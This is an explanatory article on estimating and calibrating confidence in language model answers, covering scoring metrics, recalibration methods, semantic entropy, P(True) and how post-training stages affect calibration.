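# Dedicated uncertainty outputs and retrieval-based uncertainty estimation in language models

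## What confidence in an answer means and how it is scored

Confidence estimation for language models means giving a model's answer a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a given piece of text. Chatbots built on such models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so readers can tell little about an answer's accuracy from its prose. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example in which a user asks a model for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica, then asks how sure it is of its answer. The model replies that it is "100% confident", but the answer fails a fact check.

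If a model's confidence scores were reliable, people could accept an answer scored 0.95 and look up one scored 0.55. Forecasters have used probabilities like these for decades, and much of the theory for judging them comes from weather forecasting.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into next-token probabilities that sum to one:

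$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The software then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the extended text. When tokens are drawn at random, asking the same question ten times can produce ten different answers.

The model passes text through a stack of layers before it produces logits. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes what the layers so far have computed about it. Attention weights set how much each token draws on each earlier one. Only someone who runs the model on their own machines can read these internals. A company that sells access over the internet may return token probabilities or only text, so the type of access often determines which confidence methods are possible.

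Developers can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory and compute. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and adds a learned correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original matrix.

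In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system compares the question with passages in an outside collection and adds the few that match best to the prompt. The model then writes its answer token by token as before, with its weights unchanged. Confidence estimation methods can check the answer against these passages, but retrieval also introduces new errors. The search can miss the right passage, the model can ignore it, or the passage can be false. An answer can be fully supported by a false passage, so researchers distinguish correctness from faithfulness, which is whether the retrieved text supports the answer.

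### Why free text is harder than classification

An image classifier chooses once from a fixed list of labels, so the probability of the label it picks is an obvious estimate of its confidence. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that this does not carry over to language models, because they have no fixed list of possible answers and produce a new probability distribution at every token.

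The natural substitute is the probability of the whole answer $y$ to the question $x$, the product of its $L$ token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)$$

The probability a model assigns to an answer string is the probability that it writes exactly that string, not the probability that the string is true. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question of whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in Shakespeare. "Shylock" and "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" are both right. If a model gives the short answer a probability of 0.5 and the long one 0.4, each looks doubtful, although together they give one meaning a probability of 0.9. The best-known attempt to correct for this splitting is semantic entropy, which groups sampled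 answers by meaning before computing uncertainty.

Length distorts the product as well. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and forty multiply to 0.13, even though the model was equally sure at every step. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean, $P(y \mid x)^{1/L}$. This removes the penalty on long answers, but there is no particular reason to expect the resulting per-token average to match the share of right answers. Shorinwa and colleagues also point out that a wrong token early on can make everything after it highly probable. Averaging makes this problem worse. If the model starts on the wrong surname, the remaining letters are almost certain, and they outweigh the one token where the model was unsure.

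Confidence is harder to define for longer texts because they can be partly correct. A biography may contain thirty claims, of which twenty-six are true. Giving the whole text one confidence number requires a rule for what counts as a correct biography; the alternative is to give each claim its own number. Lamb and colleagues restrict their experiments to short answers partly because calibration is less well defined when an output can be partly correct. Short answers still have to be graded, and grading introduces errors. Matching strings against a reference answer marks good paraphrases as wrong, and using another language model as the judge introduces that model's biases. These errors affect every metric below.

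### Calibration and discrimination

Take $N$ graded answers. Let $c_i$ be the confidence given to answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when

$$P(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

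so that of 100 answers given 0.8, about 80 are right. A finite sample rarely holds many answers with exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence. Lower is better. The result depends on the bins: Guo and colleagues use fifteen of equal width, while *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten and adds a variant in which every bin holds the same number of answers, as a check that the binning is not driving the result.

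Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers, and ties counting half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

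where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC can look comfortable when errors are rare, because it says little about how many false alarms a user must sit through for each error caught. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, looks at this directly. Flag the $k$ least confident answers as suspected errors. Precision $P_k$ is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, and recall $R_k$ is the share of all wrong answers that the flags catch. Then, with $R_0 = 0$,

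$$\text{PR-AUC} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Flagging answers at random gives an expected precision equal to the share of answers that are wrong, so that share is the chance level for PR-AUC. A PR-AUC of 0.30 is well above chance if 5% of answers are wrong, but no better than chance if 30% are. The chance level also depends on which class a study tries to detect. Kang and colleagues describe PR-AUC with correct answers as the target, so the chance level is the model's accuracy.

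Perhaps the most practical measure is accuracy after rejecting the least certain answers. If $S_r$ is the set that remains after a user discards the fraction $r$ with the lowest confidence, the measure is

$$\text{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S_r|}\sum_{i \in S_r} y_i$$

and a good score makes it climb steeply as $r$ grows. A single-number summary, the prediction-rejection ratio, takes the area gained over random rejection and divides it by the area that a perfect ordering would gain. Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Scores can land below zero: in the tests by Kang and colleagues, a method based on attention weights reached −0.024 on a set of school mathematics problems.

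Good calibration does not imply an ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, or vice versa. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes that a perfectly calibrated model may fail entirely to separate them, and *Truth in Contrast* (2026) does not interpret expected calibration error (ECE) on its own for the same reason. Some authors, including Kang and colleagues, use "calibration" for any rescaling of raw scores into the range from 0 to 1, even stretching them between the observed minimum and maximum. The resulting numbers look like probabilities but do not necessarily match how often answers are correct.

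### What makes a scoring rule proper

Two common measures respond to calibration and discrimination together. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and log loss (also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy) is the mean negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

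Lower is better for both. Log loss penalizes confident errors far more heavily, and a single wrong answer given a confidence of exactly 1 makes it infinite.

Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting something other than her real belief, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the estimator reports $c$, the expected penalty is

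$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $c = p$ and nowhere else. Compare the plain absolute gap $|c - y|$, which looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is $p(1-c) + (1-p)c$, a straight line in $c$. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

ECE is not a scoring rule of this kind, because it has no value for a single answer. It also does not reward informative estimates. An estimator that reports the model's overall accuracy for every question gets an ECE of zero on the data from which that accuracy comes. A familiar equivalent in meteorology is a forecast that gives the historical average for the date. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that they spread probability widely across the possible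 outcomes. They say a forecaster should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

The Brier score splits along the same line. Group the answers by the confidence they received, write $a_k$ for the accuracy in group $k$ and $\bar{a}$ for overall accuracy, and

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2 \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

The first sum is calibration error. The second sum, which is subtracted, is called resolution and measures how much the groups of answers differ in accuracy. The last term depends only on the model's overall accuracy.

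### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

When a score ranks answers well but its values are off, a recalibration map can often repair it. This is a function, fitted on graded answers held back for the purpose, that turns raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling, the simplest, divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. Neither changes the order of the classes, so the classifier's predictions and accuracy stay the same. One picks the $T$ that minimises log loss on the held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this problem is convex in $1/T$ and has a single solution as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the best $T$ is zero and every confidence becomes 1,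 so a held-out set that is too small can make overconfidence worse.

Platt scaling is for a single score $z$ per answer, such as the log-odds $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ of a raw confidence. It fits a slope and a shift:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

With $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ it reduces to temperature scaling.

Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier on a 100-class dataset from 16.5% to 1.3% by fitting a single temperature. A far more flexible correction, with a full matrix of parameters, overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.5%. These corrections all assume that the held-out data resemble the data on which people will use the model.

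Such a map $f$ cannot improve a ranking if it is strictly increasing, because $f(c_i) > f(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$. Every comparison in the AUROC formula therefore has the same result as before. PR-AUC and accuracy after rejection also depend only on the order, so they do not change either. Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever its slope $a$ is positive.

This argument covers maps applied to the final score, but people sometimes apply it more broadly. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature shifts, which is right when the temperature rescales one number per answer. It can be wrong when the temperature acts on a whole distribution and the confidence is computed afterwards. Suppose one question has class probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first has the higher top probability, but at $T = 0.5$ the top probabilities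 become 0.51 and 0.57, which reverses the order. Lamb and colleagues find the effect in practice. They fit a temperature on a Qwen model's token probabilities, sample ten answers, group them by meaning and compute semantic entropy from the groups. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about supplied passages, AUROC rises from 0.590 to 0.707 when they grade the model's single most probable continuation, which temperature does not change.

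### Ten answers, two estimators

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. Estimator A gives a confidence of 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. Estimator B gives 0.5 to all ten.

A ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1, but its confidence values are poorly calibrated. The answers at 0.9 are all right (a gap of 0.1) and the answers at 0.8 are all wrong (a gap of 0.8), so with ten equal bins the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.45$. The Brier score is $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.64 = 0.325$. B gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. Half of its answers are right, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.25. B scores better than A on ECE, Brier score and log loss, even though its confidence values don't distinguish right answers from wrong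 ones.

Recalibrating A with Platt scaling on its log-odds, using $a = 10$ and $b = -17.9$, sends 0.9 to about 0.98 and 0.8 to about 0.02. For B, any recalibration map sends 0.5 to a single number, and the best choice is still 0.5.

| Estimator | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Log loss | Accuracy after rejecting half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.857 | 100% |
| A, best temperature only | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.239 | 0.669 | 100% |
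| A, Platt scaling | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.017 | 100% |
| B, raw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 50% on average |
| B, best possible map | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 50% on average |

The split of the Brier score shows why. A's score of 0.325 is its calibration error of 0.325, minus its resolution of 0.25, plus the fixed 0.25. Recalibration removes the calibration error, and the other two terms cancel, leaving a score of 0. B has no calibration error and no resolution, so recalibration doesn't change its score.

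In the temperature-only row, confidence in A's wrong answers cannot fall to zero, as it should, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number can shrink a confidence of 0.8 towards 0.5 but never below it. The best temperature, about 4.1, moves the scores to 0.63 and 0.58, which improves log loss and Brier score but makes ECE slightly worse. A study's conclusion can therefore depend on which map it fits and which metric it reports. The Platt row overstates the improvement because it uses the same ten answers for fitting and testing, and the classes are so cleanly separated that log loss keeps falling as $a$ grows without limit.

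Milder versions of A occur in real data. In *Truth in Contrast*, one log-probability term ranks answers better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.631, but its Brier score is 0.324, which is worse than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 gets on any dataset. A new method that beats such a term on raw Brier score or ECE may have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, or its gain may be one that recalibrating the term with two fitted parameters would also produce.

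### Four positions on where the number should come from

Supporters of post-hoc extraction think a finished model's outputs, such as its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples, already separate right answers from wrong ones well enough and need at most a recalibration map. Others would train an uncertainty head, a module that reads internal signals such as hidden states and outputs a confidence or error probability, because they expect those signals to contain evidence of error that the ordinary outputs lose. A third group would train the model itself to state its confidence with each answer, so that the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Supporters of evidence-conditioned estimates would include the retrieved documents in the calculation, because they think a model's familiarity with a topic is a poor guide to whether the sources support its answer.

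## The case for reading confidence from ordinary outputs

Post-hoc extraction is the easiest of the four approaches to set up. It requires no labelled errors or training, and the same code works unchanged on new versions of a model. An uncertainty head uses the internals of one particular model, so a new version usually requires more graded answers and another round of training. The convenience of post-hoc extraction only matters if ordinary outputs contain information about correctness, and the best argument that they do comes from how developers train language models.

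### Why next-token training should calibrate whole answers

A base model has gone through pre-training only, the stage in which it learns to predict the next token. Pre-training minimises log loss, a proper scoring rule, so a model scores best by giving each possible next token its true probability. Whole answers are less straightforward, because one answer can have many phrasings. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, worked out when calibration should carry over from tokens to meanings. They sample $M = 50$ answers to a question, sort them into groups with the same meaning, and use the share of the largest group as the confidence:

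$$c(x) = \max_k \sum_{y \in G_k} P(y \mid x) \;\approx\; \max_k \frac{n_k}{M}$$

Here $G_k$ contains every phrasing of meaning $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of samples that land in it.

Suppose that when the largest group holds 70% of the probability, its answer is right only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probability of every phrasing in that group until the group holds 60% would lower the model's average log loss on those questions by about 0.02. A change this simple should be easy to learn, so pre-training ought to have found it. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such change would lower its loss. It is a plausible assumption, but still an assumption, that pre-training finds all the easy improvements.

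The argument also applies only if the model can predict, before writing anything, how its answers will divide among meanings, because it has to start adjusting at the first token. That is realistic for a question about the capital of France but not for a maths problem that takes a page of working. Consistent with this, in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including the smallest. When base models reasoned step by step through maths problems, they became underconfident: the most common answer was almost always right but made up only a weak plurality of the answers.

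### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest score is the sequence probability, because the model has already computed every token probability in the product while writing. Perplexity expresses the same information per token:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)\Bigr) = P(y \mid x)^{-1/L}$$

A perplexity of 1 means complete certainty at every token, and 2 means as much uncertainty per token as a coin flip. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two always rank answers in the same order of confidence. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the arithmetic mean instead, which hides a single doubtful token even more than the geometric mean does. If a ten-token answer has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.1, its sequence probability is 0.09, its geometric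 mean is 0.79 and its arithmetic mean is 0.90.

When the answer must be one of a few labels, such as "Yes" and "No", a model may still put much of its probability on other tokens, perhaps the start of a polite opening. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, therefore divide by the total probability of the valid labels $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid x)}$$

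On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, this raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC from 0.457, which is worse than guessing, to 0.788. The divisor differs from question to question, so this step can change the ranking, unlike an increasing recalibration map. The benefit depends heavily on the model. Averaged over seven tasks, AUROC rose by 0.210 for Gemma-3-4B and by 0.001 for GLM-4-9B.

### Scores from several answers

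Sampling $M$ answers instead of one reveals the alternatives. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over them:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\ln P(y \mid x) \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ln P(y^{(m)} \mid x)$$

It is 0 if the model always writes the same string. Different phrasings of one answer count as disagreement, however. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes this defect:

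1. Sample $M$ answers to the question.
2. Check pairs of answers for mutual entailment, usually with a small model that judges whether one sentence implies another. "Shylock" and "He serves Shylock" belong together because, given the question, each implies the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, or just count the answers, to get the group's share $p_g$.
4. Compute the entropy over groups, $\text{SE} = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$.

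Suppose ten answers to the question about Launcelot Gobbo's master fall into groups of 7 (Shylock), 2 (Antonio) and 1 (Portia). With counts as probabilities,

$$\text{SE} = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80$$

If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over strings would be $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the maximum for ten samples.

The entropy of 0.80 is not a probability. Dividing it by 2.30 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.65, which lies between 0 and 1, but there is no particular reason to treat it as the chance that Shylock is right. The share of the largest group, 0.7, is a more natural confidence estimate. Its standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. Entropy is also a property of the question rather than of any one answer, so the lone "Portia" gets the same 0.80 as the seven Shylocks. Kang and colleagues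 separate scores of this kind from scores for a question together with one answer.

Comparing all 45 pairs of answers in both directions takes 90 entailment checks on top of the ten generations, though comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes far fewer. If all ten answers were Antonio, semantic entropy would be 0, so sampling can't expose an error that the model repeats every time.

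### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) gets around the many-phrasings problem by turning free text back into a choice between two labels. The software puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token for "True". Xie and colleagues ask "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No" and normalise:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

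This needs one extra pass with a single token of output, however long the answer is.

The method comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on base models with up to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, maths word problems and code. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Adding twenty graded examples improved its calibration much more than its AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped clearly on short answers and less on long ones. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers in general, and the gap widened with model size. The models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. The study also trained a separate output,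 P(IK), to predict whether the model knows the answer.

Prompted verbal confidence is simpler still. The prompt asks the model to write a percentage or pick a phrase from a scale such as "very low" to "very high". This works when a company returns only text, and it can add just a few tokens to the same call. But the stated confidence is generated text, and it may not match the probabilities behind the answer. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that sampled responses with the same meaning come with different stated scores.

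| Method | Model calls beyond the answer itself | Token probabilities needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | None | Yes |
| Entropy over $M$ samples | $M$ generations | Yes, unless one counts identical strings |
| Semantic entropy | $M$ generations plus entailment checks | No, if one uses counts |
| P(True) | 1 call, one token of output | Yes |
| P(True) with five samples shown | 4 more generations and 1 call | Yes |
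| Verbal confidence | None, or 1 short call | No |

### The objection from post-training

Few people use base models, because developers post-train models to follow instructions and hold a conversation before releasing them. There is a lot of evidence that post-training makes the models' probabilities less well calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. ECE, computed over all four options of each question, rose by an average of 13 percentage points with instruction tuning and by almost 3 more when the question came in chat format. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy improved from 68% to 73%, but ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

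Repeated sampling can also be misleading. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 is more sensitive to the wording of a question than the base version, so ten samples from one wording can understate its uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that incentives are to blame, because most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and developers who optimise for them end up rewarding confident guesses.

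Xie and colleagues offer a more specific diagnosis, which requires some background on the main training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a learned scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with above-average reward more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and compares them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

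SFT uses the same log loss as pre-training. If $\pi$ is the model's distribution over answers and $P_{\text{data}}$ that of the training data, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln \pi(y \mid x)\bigr] = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) + \text{const}$$

where the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero only if the two distributions match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

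Rewarding correct answers encourages exaggeration, just as the absolute gap $|c - y|$ does, because the expected reward is linear in the probability the model gives each answer. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model cannot tell the two cases apart. If it answers A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$, which is highest at $p = 1$. Log loss on the same questions is lowest at $p = 0.6$.

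The DPO loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\ln \sigma\Bigl(\beta \ln \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\Bigr), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ a constant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the ratio grows, so nothing ties the absolute probability of an answer to how often it is right.

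Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a related formal argument about RL in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities, so a model can maximise it by putting all its probability on a single correct answer. This is harmless on a training question, since an answer that is always right deserves a confidence of 1. On new questions, however, the model remains nearly certain but may be less accurate.

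### The Qwen3-4B experiment

Xie and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in three ways, using the same 35,000 examples each time. The examples came from the training sets of seven tasks, four in classification and three in maths and trivia. The researchers measured confidence with normalised label probabilities on the classification tasks and with the Yes/No question on the others.

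| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, as released | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT clearly did best. The evidence that RL and DPO cause overconfidence is weaker. Both lowered ECE, and only DPO reduced AUROC. Xie and colleagues reply that ECE fell partly because accuracy rose, which mechanically narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. This is reasonable, since GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered ECE by 2.8. Ma and colleagues warn about the same artefact. But the released model had already been through RL, and the experiment includes no version from before that stage, so it cannot show what RL did. The experiment also did not include PPO.

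As a repair, Xie and colleagues propose a short round of SFT after RL. For the maths and trivia tasks, the model generates its own solutions and a correct one goes into the training set. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this self-distillation raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's own worked solutions cut it to 83.1%. The training set also contains right and wrong attempts, each labelled with the correct answer to the Yes/No question. Because the model learns from these labelled errors, the method loses one of the main advantages of post-hoc extraction and comes close to training a model to state its confidence.

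The gain in AUROC does appear to reflect better discrimination. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908, which no temperature applied to a Yes/No probability could achieve. The gain in ECE is harder to credit to SFT, because the study did not include a recalibrated version of the released model. When that model's TriviaQA answers are sorted into tenths by confidence, the mean confidence in each of the top six tenths rounds to 1.000, yet accuracy climbs from 45% to 94% across them. The confidences still rank the answers, but the differences are too small to show at three decimal places. The released model's score is therefore an example of estimator A, and a recalibration map might have corrected much of its calibration error.

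The practical test shows the same pattern. The system first answers a TriviaQA question from memory. If its confidence is below a threshold, it retrieves documents, answers again and keeps the answer with the higher confidence. Retrieving for every question added 17.8 points of accuracy to the released model. With a threshold of 0.1, it retrieved for 25% of questions and gained 9.1 points. With a threshold of 0.9, it retrieved for only 31% and gained 10.6 points, because few confidence scores fell between the two thresholds. After SFT, the retrieval rate ranged from 1.6% to 83.5% over the same thresholds. At 0.7, the model after SFT retrieved for 58% of questions and gained 18.8 points, 95% of the possible 19.8.

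Most of that advantage comes from better control over how often the model retrieves. When both models retrieved for about a fifth of questions, the repaired one gained 8.3 points (at a 19.4% retrieval rate) and the released one 7.9 (at 21.5%). An operator of the released model could also ignore the raw values and retrieve for the 58% of questions on which it is least confident, but Xie and colleagues do not report that comparison.

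### Independent tests of the diagnosis

Other groups confirm that GRPO can make models overconfident. Ma and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on maths problems and tested the model on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their preferred measure, ECE restricted to the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so in this test overconfidence increased even after accounting for better accuracy.

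The claim about PPO fares worse. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that perturbing a given gene would have a strong effect on cells, with the log-likelihood of the real outcome as the reward. GRPO ended with an ECE of 0.29, but PPO reached 0.04. The culprit was a detail of GRPO, which turns the reward $r_i$ of each answer in a group into

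$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Once the model's predictions have settled above 0.5, rewards vary more when the effect is absent than when it is present. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which then shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it. Without this division, GRPO was as well calibrated as PPO. The result shows that PPO's update method does not cause overconfidence under every reward. However, the reward here was a proper scoring rule applied to a stated probability, so PPO may still cause overconfidence when the reward only marks answers as right or wrong.

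Studies disagree about whether SFT harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found the base and SFT versions better calibrated than the DPO version, as the theory implies. Tan and colleagues measured Olmo2-7B, whose developers publish every training stage, and found an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RL. When they had the base model score the final model's answers, ECE was 0.027, which suggests that most of the increase had already occurred by the end of SFT. Different measures may explain some of the disagreement, since the Mistral comparison used groups of sampled answers and the Olmo2 comparison used average token probabilities. The training data probably matter more. Log loss calibrates a model to the data it trains on, and Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same seven tasks, whereas a general instruction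 dataset may not closely resemble trivia questions.

Other scores became better calibrated across the same three Olmo2 checkpoints. The ECE of verbal confidence fell from 0.300 to 0.227 and then to 0.205, and the ECE of semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.258 to 0.191.

### Repairing the numbers without retraining the model

Some of the damage is easy to undo. Chat formats mark which text came from the user and which from the model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that P(True) is on average 0.16 higher when an answer appears in the model's turn than when the same answer appears in the user's. Putting the answer in the user's turn lowers ECE by about 0.10 and requires no extra computation.

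Another label-free option is to use the base model as a reference. Tan and colleagues average the probabilities that the base model assigns to the tokens in the chat model's answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit a temperature to match the chat model's confidence to the base model's. They give less weight to questions on which the two models disagree, because those push the temperature too high. Both methods need access to the base model, which is rarely possible for closed commercial systems.

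With graded answers, one can fit a temperature directly. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an RL-trained model on three different evaluations. The averages below, from the results of Tan and colleagues, allow a broader comparison, covering three chat models on five datasets.

| Confidence estimate | Needs graded answers? | Mean ECE | Mean Brier score |
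|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | No | 0.370 | 0.354 |
| P(True) | No | 0.370 | 0.370 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled | No | 0.357 | 0.341 |
| Verbal confidence | No | 0.287 | 0.312 |
| Base model scores the answer | No | 0.164 | 0.223 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 0.087 | 0.201 |

All four raw scores have a worse mean Brier score than the 0.25 that a constant 0.5 would get, so they are not usable as probabilities. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, brings the average below 0.25. It also beats the base-model method, except on MMLU. For Llama 3.1-8B on MMLU, the two methods have similar ECEs (0.031 for temperature scaling and 0.038 for the base model), but their Brier scores are 0.202 and 0.147. With calibration error about equal, a gap that large indicates that the base model better separates right from wrong answers, which suggests that post-training reduced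 this model's discrimination as well as its calibration.

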